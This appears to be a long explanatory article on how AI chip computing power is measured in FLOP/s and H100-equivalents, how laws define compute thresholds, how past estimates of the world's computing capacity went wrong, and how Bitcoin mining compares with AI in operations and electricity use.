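The last column includes multiplications that the chip skips when half of a matrix's entries are zero in a set pattern, known as structured sparsity. Most large models don't have this pattern, so the lower figure applies to them.

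The B300 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 at 16-bit matrix arithmetic, not counting operations on zeros that the chips can skip. An advertisement could truthfully claim twenty times the FLOP/s by comparing the B300's highest rating, which uses lower precision and counts the skipped operations, with the H100's 989 trillion for ordinary 16-bit matrices. At 64 bits, which many physics simulations need, the B300 has about a fiftieth of the H100's speed, because NVIDIA gave most of the space on the chip to shorter formats.

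Even the lower ratings are theoretical peaks. Well-optimised training typically reaches 35 to 50 per cent of the peak, and less careful work can fall to 10 or 20 per cent. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent when it trained Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, that training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. On 16,384 H100s it would take 27 days at the rated 16-bit speed, but 66 days at 41 per cent of that speed. A B300 running at 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak does 1,000 trillion FLOP/s, a twentieth of its highest rating.

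Raising utilisation from 40 to 50 per cent also yields a quarter more training from the same hardware, and a count of chip sales would not include this gain. In September 2025 NVIDIA announced a system with separate GPUs for processing prompts and for generating text. Each type of GPU is suited to its task, so the system can do more work with the same rated FLOP/s.

### Square roots and exponentials

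Some operations are neither additions nor multiplications, and there is no agreed way to count them. For this reason, Folding@home, the protein-simulation project, published two totals. Folding@home's *FLOPS* explains that the "native" count treated a square root as one operation because a GPU can do it as one. The "x86" count estimated the work for the kind of processor found in most personal computers, and it treated a square root as 15 operations. An exponential counted as 1 operation in the native count and 20 in the x86 count.

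Folding@home estimated that functions such as exponentials made up about a tenth of the instructions and that the x86 total was roughly double the native one. The exact ratio depends on the mix of operations. For example, ninety simple operations and ten exponentials would count as 100 native operations or 290 x86 operations.

The project's program for ATI graphics cards had to calculate forces twice, while its program for NVIDIA cards calculated them once. The native count included the duplicate work, but the x86 count excluded it and was half as large. An ATI card and an NVIDIA card with the same native rate could therefore differ about fourfold in the x86 count. The x86 count was closer to a measure of how much of the simulation a card completed, whereas the native count measured how busy the hardware was.

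Chip makers had the same choice. *Flipping the FLOPS* (Davies, 2013) describes the rules at the chip designer ARM, which counted additions and multiplications that a programmer could request directly, but not functions such as sines. ARM also excluded operations that did not fully meet the IEEE standard for floating-point arithmetic. That standard had no 8-bit or 4-bit format, so most of the B300's rated speed would not have counted under ARM's rules.

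Today's AI ratings have dropped ARM's restriction on precision but kept its restriction to additions and multiplications, so they still don't reflect some improvements. The attention step in a language model requires many exponentials, and NVIDIA's B300 computes them twice as fast as its predecessor, the B200, yet the two chips have the same 8-bit and 16-bit ratings.

### Adding up the world's AI chips

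Epoch AI, a research group, avoids very large numbers of FLOP/s by expressing every chip as a number of H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines the unit as

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak 8-bit rate of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit rate of an H100.

The rates are for ordinary matrix calculations, in which the chip doesn't skip zeros. They can be for 8-bit floating-point numbers or 8-bit whole numbers, and operations on whole numbers aren't strictly FLOP. Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose 8-bit precision because companies now widely use it to run models, and leading laboratories also use it for training.

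The database covers the main AI chips from NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds the Chinese company Cambricon. The database leaves out gaming cards, although some people use them for AI. Most manufacturers don't publish sales figures for each chip, so Epoch AI estimates NVIDIA's by dividing its AI hardware revenue among the models on sale, then dividing each model's share by an estimated price.

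NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that, outside China, the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next by October 2025, which provides a check on the method. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The first figure is too high and the second is 15 per cent too low, so the errors partly cancel. In H100-equivalents, the model's total is about 10.7 million, 8 per cent below the total of about 11.6 million from Huang's figures. Other companies disclose less, and Epoch AI has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon. In most of Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower.

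Those intervals mainly reflect uncertainty about how many chips exist. How many H100s a chip is equivalent to is a separate question and depends on which specification one compares. In the table, the 8-bit column uses Epoch AI's data, and the other columns use the manufacturers' specifications.

| Chip | 8-bit arithmetic | 16-bit arithmetic | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
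| Google TPU v4 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| NVIDIA A100 (80 GB) | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| AMD MI300X | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The two arithmetic columns usually agree, as Epoch AI says, because halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. The TPU v4 is an exception: it is no faster at 8 bits than at 16, so it equals half as many H100s when the comparison uses 8 bits. Comparing chips by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed makes a bigger difference. An H20 equals 0.15 H100s in arithmetic speed but 1.2 in memory bandwidth, which often limits text generation.

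Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as computing speed. By that measure, the world's total capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Using FLOP/s as a stand-in for the capacity to run agents would have understated the growth factor by nearly half.

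Epoch AI's latest explicit total is more than 15 million H100-equivalents, from its January 2026 *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which used NVIDIA data ending in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* later estimated that 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips made up roughly 40 per cent of the world's supply at the end of 2025. At 2.53 H100-equivalents each, those chips make 8.6 million, which implies a world total of about 21 million. If the stock also grew 2.6-fold during 2026, it would reach about 55 million by the end of the year, or roughly 37 to 83 million with the usual margin of about 1.5 times in either direction.

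The growth rate depends on the starting date. Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 2.7 to 4.1. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarise a more recent estimate that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge of roughly sixfold in 2023. The older rate includes that surge, so the newer one is better for projecting current sales forward. Over three years, growth of 3.3-fold a year multiplies sales by 36, while growth of 2.5-fold multiplies them by 16.

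### Tracking each kind of chip separately

H100-equivalents make most sense for chips that resemble an H100, and chip designs are becoming more varied. One response is to model each type of chip separately, including what currently limits it, instead of relying on a single total.

Chips with built-in memory are the clearest case for this. Groq's chips keep the model's parameters on the same silicon as the arithmetic circuits and can read 150 terabytes per second, while a B300 reads 8 terabytes per second from its separate memory chips. For text generation at one FLOP per byte, the higher bandwidth raises the limit from 8 trillion FLOP/s to 150 trillion. But on-chip memory is expensive and bulky, so a large model has to be spread over many chips. The approach is no longer marginal, since NVIDIA paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology. Trackers commonly count only the bandwidth of separate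 memory chips, which would put Groq's bandwidth at zero.

The Korean company FuriosaAI builds its chips around tensor contraction, which generalises matrix multiplication to tables with more than two dimensions. A FLOP on such a chip is the same unit of work as on other chips, although some engineers conclude otherwise. Each entry of the result is still a sum of products, and it takes the same number of multiplications and additions as on a chip built around matrix multiplication. Handling the whole contraction at once lets the chip reuse more of the data it has loaded. This improves utilisation, so the rated FLOP/s can mislead a buyer.

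Hard-wired models are a more serious problem for the FLOP as a unit. The start-up Taalas builds a particular model directly into a chip's circuits, so the chip doesn't have to fetch most of the model's parameters from memory. The chip may run that model extremely fast, but it can't run a different design or help train the next model. Adding its speed to a world total would therefore repeat the mistake made with mining ASICs, though in a milder form because the chip does perform neural-network arithmetic.

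New designs can also make estimates based on electricity wrong. If a company such as d-Matrix succeeds in saving power by computing inside or close to the memory, a power station could support more AI than an estimate based on current NVIDIA chips would show. Specialised chips may also become cheaper to develop. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, said in 2026 that adapting the company's library of standard circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months, and that a program now does it overnight on one GPU.

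A separate model for each type of chip would have to cover its design, manufacture and use. Cerebras, for example, makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer and depends on a special process at the manufacturer TSMC. For GPUs, low utilisation is the bigger limit. Building separate models takes far more work than keeping one total, and people would still want to compare a thousand Groq chips with a thousand GPUs. Measuring both on the same task, as Li's index tries to do for agents, seems a more practical first step.

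### Why the simple count has worked

For now, most of the world's AI chips are similar enough for a total in FLOP/s to be informative. Epoch AI attributes over 60 per cent of their computing capacity to NVIDIA and much of the rest to Google and Amazon, whose chips also spend most of their time multiplying matrices. Even people who favour separate models expect GPUs to dominate until about 2028.

There is also good evidence that the number of FLOP used to train a model is related to what it can do. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, fell smoothly as training compute rose, by about 11 per cent for each tenfold increase. Some trends in the study held over a more than ten-million-fold range. OpenAI later successfully predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute,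 which would have been very unlikely if a FLOP were a meaningless unit.

Compute partly predicts a model's ability, as measured by benchmarks, and not only its loss. David Owen's 2024 study *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* used models' compute to predict scores on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. When it extrapolated to ten times the compute of the models behind the prediction, the average error was 6 percentage points for the overall score and 18 points for individual tasks, so compute is a better guide to general ability than to any particular skill.

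Differences in precision have little effect on the long-term trend in training compute. Our World in Data reports that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The figures come from Epoch AI, which makes no adjustment for precision and even counts whole-number operations for some older models, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. If every developer had moved from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers over those 16 years, and an 8-bit operation were worth a quarter of a 32-bit one, the growth rate would fall from 4.3-fold to 3.9-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues likewise found mostly consistent trends for AI supercomputers whether they used 16-bit speed or the highest speed at any precision from 8 to 32 bits.

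This evidence covers operations used in training, so it doesn't show that the rated speed of all the world's chips would predict capability equally well. There is also less of it for the newest models, because developers have become more secretive. About half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, and the highest, 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on Epoch AI's own index of capabilities in November 2026.

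### How laws define the unit

Governments that regulate AI by the amount of computing have to say which operations count. US export controls on chips use a score called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-adds per second × bits per number.

The rule uses a chip's speed on ordinary matrices, without skipping zeros, and takes the highest score among the precisions the chip supports. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It runs half as fast at 16 bits, which gives the same score.

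Weighting by bits therefore removes much but not all of the ambiguity. A B300 scores 40,000 at 16 or 8 bits and 60,000 at 4 bits, because NVIDIA raised its 4-bit speed by more than the usual factor of two. It counts as 3.8 H100s by TPP and 2.5 by Epoch AI's method.

The score also ignores memory. IFP, a US think tank, puts the H100 and the similar H200 at almost ten times the threshold for controls. NVIDIA designed the H20 to comply with the rules. It scores 2,368, just below a limit of 2,400, but in some cases it generates text about as well as an H100. In January 2026 the US government relaxed its policy on sales to China and added a limit on memory bandwidth. It agreed to consider licences case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. The bandwidth limit covers only DRAM, which sits in separate chips, so a processor with all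 its memory on the chip itself meets that limit automatically.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 counted operations in training instead. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California repeated the phrase in a law on advanced AI models later that year. Including integer operations closes a loophole, since a developer could otherwise train with integers and report no FLOP. The phrase also covers the kind of operations used in Bitcoin mining.

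At the rate of late November 2026, and with the 4,336 word operations per hash counted earlier, the Bitcoin network would pass the threshold almost at once:

- 1.04 × 10^21 hashes per second × 4,336 ≈ 4.5 × 10^24 integer operations per second
- 10^26 ÷ (4.5 × 10^24) ≈ 22 seconds

Counting only the 1,200 additions in each hash as integer operations gives 80 seconds, while counting the whole hash as one operation gives about 27 hours. No amount of mining would have required a report, because the threshold applied to the computing power used to train a model, and mining doesn't train one.

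The qualifying words matter even more in the order's second threshold, which was for computing clusters. It covered machines in a single data centre, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second "for training AI". One S21 XP mining machine performs about 1.17 × 10^18 word operations per second, so 86 of them would exceed 10^20. That would be a very small mining farm, using only about 310 kilowatts. But the machines cannot train AI, and they don't have the fast network.

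The order did not specify the precision at which to count an AI cluster's operations. A site needs 40,000 B300s to reach the threshold of 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, 20,000 at 8 bits and fewer than 7,000 at 4 bits. A company with 10,000 of these chips would have been above the threshold if it used the 4-bit rating and below it if it used either of the others.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. It defines such an operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. An assignment only stores a value, so a literal reading would give a higher total than the usual count of additions and multiplications. The Act doesn't weight operations by precision, and it leaves out integer operations. Bitcoin mining doesn't count toward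 the threshold, both because SHA-256 contains no floating-point operations and because the Act counts only operations used to train a model.

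## What went wrong when forecasters added up the world's computing?

To add up the world's computing, forecasters have to measure microwave ovens, games consoles and supercomputers in one unit, whereas a law can define which operations count when a company trains a single model. Forecasters have wanted a world total because it seems to show how much hardware a future AI could use. In one series of estimates, the total rose by a factor of up to 5,000 in three years, then fell when someone worked out what the hardware would cost. The reduced total later appeared in a comparison with Bitcoin.

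### Counting the computers of 2007

The series began with *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011), which covers 1986 to 2007. Hilbert and López multiplied the number of installed devices of each type by the performance of that type, as *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity* (López and Hilbert, 2012) explains.

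They put the devices into two groups. General-purpose computers do whatever their users choose, and include PCs, servers, supercomputers, games consoles, mobile phones and pocket calculators. Application-specific computers do a fixed job inside another device. Nobody could list every kind, since even a roulette wheel is strictly an application-specific random number generator, so Hilbert and López picked three:

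- digital signal processors, which convert between analogue and digital signals in phones, modems and CD players
- microcontrollers, which run household appliances and parts of cars
- graphics chips (GPUs)

In 2007 the general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second. The three specialised kinds added 1.9 × 10^20, for a total of about 2 × 10^20. Specialised devices had 97 per cent of this capacity, up from 59 per cent in 1986. Graphics chips also had 97 per cent of the specialised capacity, or about 94 per cent of the total. Signal processors and microcontrollers together had slightly less capacity than the general-purpose computers.

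This classification put a home computer's main processor in one group and its graphics chip in the other. The Radeon cards that people used to mine bitcoin in 2011 would have counted as application-specific, like the controller in a washing machine. But 2007 was also the year NVIDIA released CUDA, its software for running other kinds of program on graphics chips. The application-specific group therefore included both chips that could never do another job and the forerunners of today's AI chips.

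The unit caused a further problem. Hilbert and López (2012) explain in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* that they used millions of instructions per second (MIPS), as measured by a test program called Dhrystone. They chose it because most statistics from the 1980s and 1990s came in that form, not because they thought it was better than the alternatives. Dhrystone contains no floating-point arithmetic, but supercomputers and graphics chips were usually rated in FLOP/s, so Hilbert and López converted those ratings into MIPS. They acknowledged in 2011 that the performance of specialised devices is often hard to express in MIPS.

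A rough check suggests that the graphics figure is too high. About a billion PCs were in use at the time, so 1.84 × 10^20 instructions per second is about 180 billion per PC. The GeForce 8800 GTX, one of the fastest gaming cards then on sale, was rated at 346 billion FLOP/s, and most PCs had much slower graphics circuits. Either the inventory overstated the chips' performance or it counted several instructions for each FLOP.

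An error of that size hardly affects Hilbert and López's point that specialised devices had more capacity than general-purpose ones, since the ratio was about 30 to 1. The error matters more to anyone who reads the total as FLOP/s.

### Seven more years of growth

Vipul Naik guessed in early 2014 that all the world's computers, running at full capacity, could perform between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP/s. His estimate appeared in research notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. The notes don't show how he arrived at that range, but applying the inventory's growth rates gives the lower end.

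From 1986 to 2007, according to Hilbert and López, general-purpose capacity grew by 61 per cent a year and specialised capacity by 86 per cent. Seven more years at those rates would multiply the first by 28 and the second by 77:

- general-purpose: 6.4 × 10^18 × 28 ≈ 1.8 × 10^20
- specialised: 1.9 × 10^20 × 77 ≈ 1.5 × 10^22

(Naik's notes use 58 and 83 per cent, which are growth rates per person. They lower the result by about a tenth.)

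The table shows how each step raised the total, including a later adjustment by another researcher for growth up to 2016.

| Step | Total per second | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computers, 2007 | 6.4 × 10^18 | |
| Add specialised devices | 2.0 × 10^20 | 31-fold |
| Extend the trend to early 2014 | 1.5 × 10^22 | 75-fold |
| Take the top of Naik's range | 10^24 | 70-fold |
| Adjust for growth to 2016 | 3 × 10^24 | 3-fold |

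Without the specialised devices, the extrapolation would have reached 1.8 × 10^20, about 80 times less. Nothing in the inventory supports the top of the range, which seems to be a very generous allowance for uncertainty.

Naik did include warnings, though they were much harder to repeat than the figure of 10^22 to 10^24. In the notes, Naik writes that specialised chips "can't really be repurposed", so the existing ones are of little help with new tasks. Naik also mentions claims that Bitcoin ran at 1 to 100 exaFLOP/s, but points out that ASICs did most of that work. The notes leave open how to convert MIPS to FLOP/s, and Naik adds that running every computer at full capacity would take a prohibitive amount of energy.

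The main warning was also too broad. Naik called the entire application-specific group ASICs, although most of its capacity was in graphics chips. Someone who followed the warning strictly would have dismissed 97 per cent of the 2007 total, including the type of chip that AI researchers were about to adopt.

### What the hardware would have cost

Katja Grace (2016), of the research group AI Impacts, checked the range by working out its price:

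1. Naik's figures were two years old. At a growth rate of about 85 per cent a year, the total should have tripled, to between 3 × 10^22 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s.
2. The cheapest hardware that AI Impacts knew of cost about $3 per billion FLOP/s, or $3 × 10^−9 for each FLOP/s.
3. Multiplying the two gives about $10^14 to $10^16.
4. All the wealth in the world came to about $2.5 × 10^14, so computers would have made up between 40 and 4,000 per cent of it.

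Grace considered whether very large projects might get their computing much more cheaply. But the price data already included supercomputers, and the supercomputer Titan, built from GPUs and ordinary processors, did not seem cheaper for its speed than its components. A wrong figure for world wealth couldn't explain the result either, because the annual cost of computing was just as implausible. AI Impacts (2016) assumed that hardware lasts three years, which makes the cost $1 a year per billion FLOP/s. At that rate, the computing in Naik's original range would have cost 13 to 1,300 per cent of the world's annual output.

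To replace the range, AI Impacts estimated computing capacity from hardware spending and performance per dollar. Hilbert and López describe this as the main alternative to their own method, which uses the number of devices and the performance of each. Estimates of world hardware spending in 2015 ran from $300 billion to $1,500 billion, partly because some sources seem to include more kinds of equipment. At $3 per billion FLOP/s, that money would buy 1 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Three years of purchases at the same level would total 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

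AI Impacts then divided the lower end by four, mainly because the world had probably bought less in earlier years and some hardware was not the cheapest kind. This gave 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, less than the 2007 inventory. The world was unlikely to have lost computing capacity since 2007, so AI Impacts raised the lower end to the inventory's 2 × 10^20, treating one instruction as one FLOP. The final range was 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s at the end of 2015.

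Hardware on that scale would cost 0.3 to 1.9 per cent of world output a year. This is believable, but it only weakly confirms the estimate, because AI Impacts had calculated the upper end from actual spending at the same price. The lower end comes from the 2007 inventory, whose figure for graphics chips is uncertain.

The new range also implied that capacity had grown by at most 25 per cent a year since 2007, after growing several times as fast for two decades. AI Impacts had no firm explanation for the slowdown, but suggested that hardware prices might have stopped falling so quickly, or that people might have begun to spend less on hardware.

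### The price was probably wrong too

The price of $3 per billion FLOP/s probably explains much of the puzzle. At that price, an AMD Radeon HD 7970, rated at 3.79 trillion 32-bit FLOP/s, would have cost over $11,000. It went on sale in 2012 for $549, or about 14.5 cents per billion FLOP/s. A price of $3 is easier to defend for complete machines doing 64-bit arithmetic, but most of the capacity in the inventory came from graphics chips, whose advertised ratings are for 32-bit arithmetic. Grace's check may therefore have applied a price for 64-bit operations to a total made up largely of 32-bit ones.

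At the HD 7970's price, the range in Grace's check would cost between $4.3 trillion and $430 trillion, or roughly 2 to 170 per cent of world wealth. The top of that range is still impossible. The bottom is no longer absurd, but it is probably too high, because it would have taken nearly all the money in AI Impacts' highest estimate of three years' hardware spending.

The estimate based on spending also changes. If all the money had been spent on cards like the HD 7970, three years of purchases would have provided 6 × 10^21 to 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. The real total must have been lower, because people also bought slower processors, screens and storage. But this ceiling allows for growth of 46 to 75 per cent a year since 2007, so computing capacity may have kept growing much faster than AI Impacts thought.

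Grace's own check of the 2007 inventory also counts against the $3 price. It used a hardware price of about $5 per billion instructions per second, which put the value of the world's computers at $1 trillion, or 1.5 per cent of that year's world output. If an instruction equals a FLOP, a price of $3 in 2015 would mean that computing had become only 40 per cent cheaper in eight years.

Electricity use provides a check that doesn't depend on prices. The HD 7970 uses up to 250 watts, so it performs about 15 billion FLOP per joule. Hardware that efficient would need about 660 gigawatts to run at 10^22 FLOP/s, the bottom of Naik's range. Hilbert and López estimated that people used only 6 to 9 per cent of the capacity of general-purpose computers, and at 7 per cent the power falls to 46 gigawatts. That is less than the electricity use of all computing, which Naik put at roughly 1 petawatt-hour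 a year, or an average of 114 gigawatts. On the same assumptions, the top of his range would need 4,600 gigawatts, about 40 times that average.

The three suspected causes therefore did not contribute equally to the high total. Including specialised devices made the biggest difference, but those devices existed, so counting them was a mistake only if they were all assumed to be able to do other work. The extrapolated trend may have been too steep, though probably not by a factor of a hundred. Equating instructions with FLOP mattered mainly for graphics chips, because they had nearly all the capacity. Hilbert and López had converted the chips' FLOP/s into instructions per second, and later writers converted them back at one instruction per FLOP. If the original conversion had used, say, three instructions per FLOP, the later figure for those chips would have been three times too high. The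 largest clear error was the extra factor of 70 at the top of Naik's range, which came from none of the three causes.

AI Impacts has since marked its page as out of date and possibly inaccurate even for 2015. It refers readers to a newer analysis that covers only GPUs and Google's TPUs.

### Sixty times every other computer

By 2018, a participant in an online discussion had compared Bitcoin's computing power with the revised total, citing Grace for the total. They put Bitcoin at 10^23 FLOP/s and called this 60 times the power of all other computers combined, though they mentioned that the network could only mine.

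The ratio of 60 is easy to reconstruct. At the old factor of 12,700 FLOP per hash, 10^23 FLOP/s corresponds to 7.9 EH/s, a rate the network reached in 2017. Dividing 10^23 by 1.5 × 10^21, the top of the AI Impacts range, gives 67, which is close enough for figures this rough. Dividing by the bottom of the range would have given 500. The comparison also used different years, 2017 for the network and 2015 for the other computers.

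Another participant was puzzled, because a ratio of 60 would mean that over 98 per cent of humanity's computing capacity was in the Bitcoin network. Someone explained in reply that the miners' ASICs computed about 100,000 times as many hashes per second as general-purpose processors for the same money. The claim might then be true in the sense that all the world's other computers, if they started mining, would add only a couple of per cent to the hash rate. But mining had not used up most of the world's general-purpose capacity.

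The reply's estimate can be tested using gaming cards, which can perform roughly 7,600 FLOP in the time they take to compute one hash. If all 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s had come from such cards, they could have computed about 2 × 10^17 hashes per second, or 2.5 per cent of the network's rate. Ordinary processors are worse at mining, so the real share would have been smaller. The Bitcoin network could therefore compute far more hashes than all other computers combined, but it was not ahead in other kinds of computing.

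### From operations to minds

Some forecasters also converted world totals into human brains. The 2011 paper assumed that a brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, and that each connection carries at most 1,000 nerve impulses per second, which gives 10^17 impulses per second for one brain. General-purpose computers, at 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second, would therefore match 64 brains.

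Within a week of the paper's publication, Leitl (2011) quoted this comparison on a mailing list, in the thread *IBM's Watson on Jeopardy tonight*. Someone there had suggested that a computer that tied with a human on a television quiz was on a par with humans, and Leitl offered the paper as a different view.

The figure of 64 depends on which devices are counted and how often neurons are assumed to fire. Hilbert and López say on their web page that the figure covers all computing devices combined, but it leaves out the specialised ones. Adding them raises it to nearly 2,000. Neurons usually fire far less often than 1,000 times a second. If they fired once a second on average, a brain would handle 10^14 impulses a second, and the general-purpose computers alone would match 64,000 people. All these figures treat an impulse at one connection as equal to one computer instruction, and the paper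 gives no argument for doing so.

AI Impacts used published estimates of how many FLOP/s are equivalent to a brain, which ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25, with a median of 10^18. At the median, all the world's hardware could have run 200 to 1,500 minds, if someone had the software and could use every computer to run it. The most favourable figures gave about 50 million minds, which would have added nearly 1 per cent to the world's population. The least favourable gave one fifty-thousandth of a mind.

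The brain estimates were therefore far more uncertain than the hardware estimates. The top of AI Impacts' hardware range is 7.5 times the bottom, while the highest brain estimate is more than 300 billion times the lowest, so even an exact count of the world's computers would have barely narrowed the answer.

The estimates differ so much partly because some are of the computing needed to do the brain's work and others are of the computing needed to simulate its cells. Naik's notes mention a simulation of one second of brain activity that took 82,944 processors 40 minutes. It ran on Japan's K computer at about 10 petaFLOP/s, so it used up to 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP. It covered only about 1 per cent of the brain's network. Scaling it to the whole network gives 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s for one brain in real time, which is more than AI Impacts' estimate for all the computers in the world. But a more efficient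 program would lower that figure without any change in the brain, just as better mining software changed the number of FLOP per hash.

Later work mostly lowered the top of the range. In a 2020 review for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 per cent. The table shows how the number of minds changes with the figure used.

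| FLOP/s per brain | Minds at 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s | Minds at 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^13 (lowest in 2016) | 7 million | 50 million |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's central figure) | 200,000 | 1.5 million |
| 10^18 (median in 2016) | 200 | 1,500 |
| 10^21 (Carlsmith's unlikely upper figure) | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 10^25 (highest in 2016) | 0.00002 | 0.00015 |

Replacing the 2016 median with Carlsmith's central figure multiplies the number of minds by a thousand, with the same hardware. Every row also treats the total as one pool of computing, although it was spread over home computers, phones and appliances, most of which had too little memory for a large model and only slow connections to one another.

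### A total that follows the largest specialised chip

Such totals are likely to become less informative as chips become more specialised. Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth gave an economic reason to expect this in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021). They argue that for decades most buyers wanted the same general-purpose processors, and that their money paid for faster ones, which attracted more buyers.

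The slower general-purpose processors improve, the longer a chip designed for one task stays ahead of them, so it becomes worthwhile to design chips for more tasks. Buyers who switch to these chips no longer help pay for better general-purpose processors, which then improve even more slowly, giving other buyers a reason to switch too.

If every computer had the same kind of processor, a rise in the total would mean more capacity for almost any task. But in the 2018 figures, specialised Bitcoin machines accounted for 10^23 and all other computers for only 1.5 × 10^21. Doubling all the other computers would have raised the total by 1.5 per cent, whereas it would have dropped by nearly 10 per cent if a fall in bitcoin's price had led miners to switch off a tenth of their machines. Changes in the total would therefore have mostly reflected changes in Bitcoin mining, which made it a poor way to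 track the resources available for AI.

Comparisons over long periods have a similar problem, because the mix of devices changes. DeLong (2026), in *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*, put a home computer at 10^14 operations per second and guessed that the whole world had a tenth of that in 1986, with a link to Hilbert and López. Their inventory gives 7.3 × 10^14 instructions per second for 1986, or 3 × 10^14 for general-purpose computers alone. If one operation on a modern chip is equivalent to one instruction from 1986, the world then had three to seven times the capacity of the home computer. Most of the specialised capacity came from microcontrollers in 1986 but from graphics chips by 2007, so the growth between the two dates is partly a change in what the total measured.

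## Which comparisons between mining and AI are sound?

Mining and AI can be compared by energy use and chip spending without a conversion factor, because both industries use megawatt-hours and dollars, although most of the figures are estimates. Operation counts are harder to compare, since an operation on a microcontroller from 1986 is hardly the same unit as one on a modern GPU.

### Electricity

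Nobody meters the whole Bitcoin network, so its electricity use has to be estimated. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index* assumes that miners run only profitable machines, and gives a best guess between a lower and an upper limit. The centre's newest estimate relies largely on a survey of companies with a little over half of the hash rate. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026) reports this estimate as about 190 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year in December 2025, an average of 21.7 gigawatts, up from 138 TWh a year in June 2024.

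The estimate is preliminary, but the hash rate limits how far off it can be. The network ran at about 1,070 EH/s at the start of 2026, so 21.7 gigawatts works out to 20 joules per trillion hashes. The centre's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* put the average at 28.2 joules in June 2024, and Bitmain's S21 XP uses 13.5. The network would have used 14.4 gigawatts if every machine had been an S21 XP, and 32 gigawatts if the average had been 30 joules.

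The power used by AI chips is easy to confuse with the power used by whole sites. Epoch AI multiplied the number of AI chips sold by their rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networks and cooling. The result was about 30 gigawatts for all chips sold by the end of 2025, which implies about 12 gigawatts for the chips alone. Epoch AI says elsewhere that a site typically uses about twice as much power as its chips, which would make the total about 24 gigawatts.

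These are maximum ratings, not measured consumption. Business Today (2026), citing a Stanford study, reported that AI data centres "were using" 29.6 gigawatts, including 11.8 for the chips. Those numbers are so close to Epoch AI's that they probably come from the same calculation rather than independently confirming it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that companies had bought chips equivalent to 20 million H100s by the end of 2025 but had only about 16 million in operation.

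The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates consumption instead. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030. A news brief, Tech Jacks Solutions' *IEA*, gives the 2030 figure as about 465 TWh, which implies about 155 TWh in 2025. Consumption grew by 50 per cent in 2025, so by December the annualised rate was probably near 190 TWh, about the same as Bitcoin's.

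AI has since overtaken Bitcoin mining in electricity use. Tom's Hardware reports a forecast by the research company Gartner that AI servers will use 175 TWh in 2026, or 31 per cent of the 565 TWh consumed by data centres. Gartner counts cooling separately, at 195 TWh for all data centres. If AI servers need cooling in proportion to their power, their total is about 267 TWh, some 40 per cent above Cambridge's estimate for Bitcoin.

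| Estimate | Gigawatts | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge: Bitcoin, December 2025 | 21.7 | Average use by miners |
| Epoch AI: AI chips sold by end of 2025 | 12 | Maximum rating, chips only |
| Epoch AI: the same chips | 30 | Maximum rating, whole sites |
| IEA: AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 18 | Average use, whole sites |
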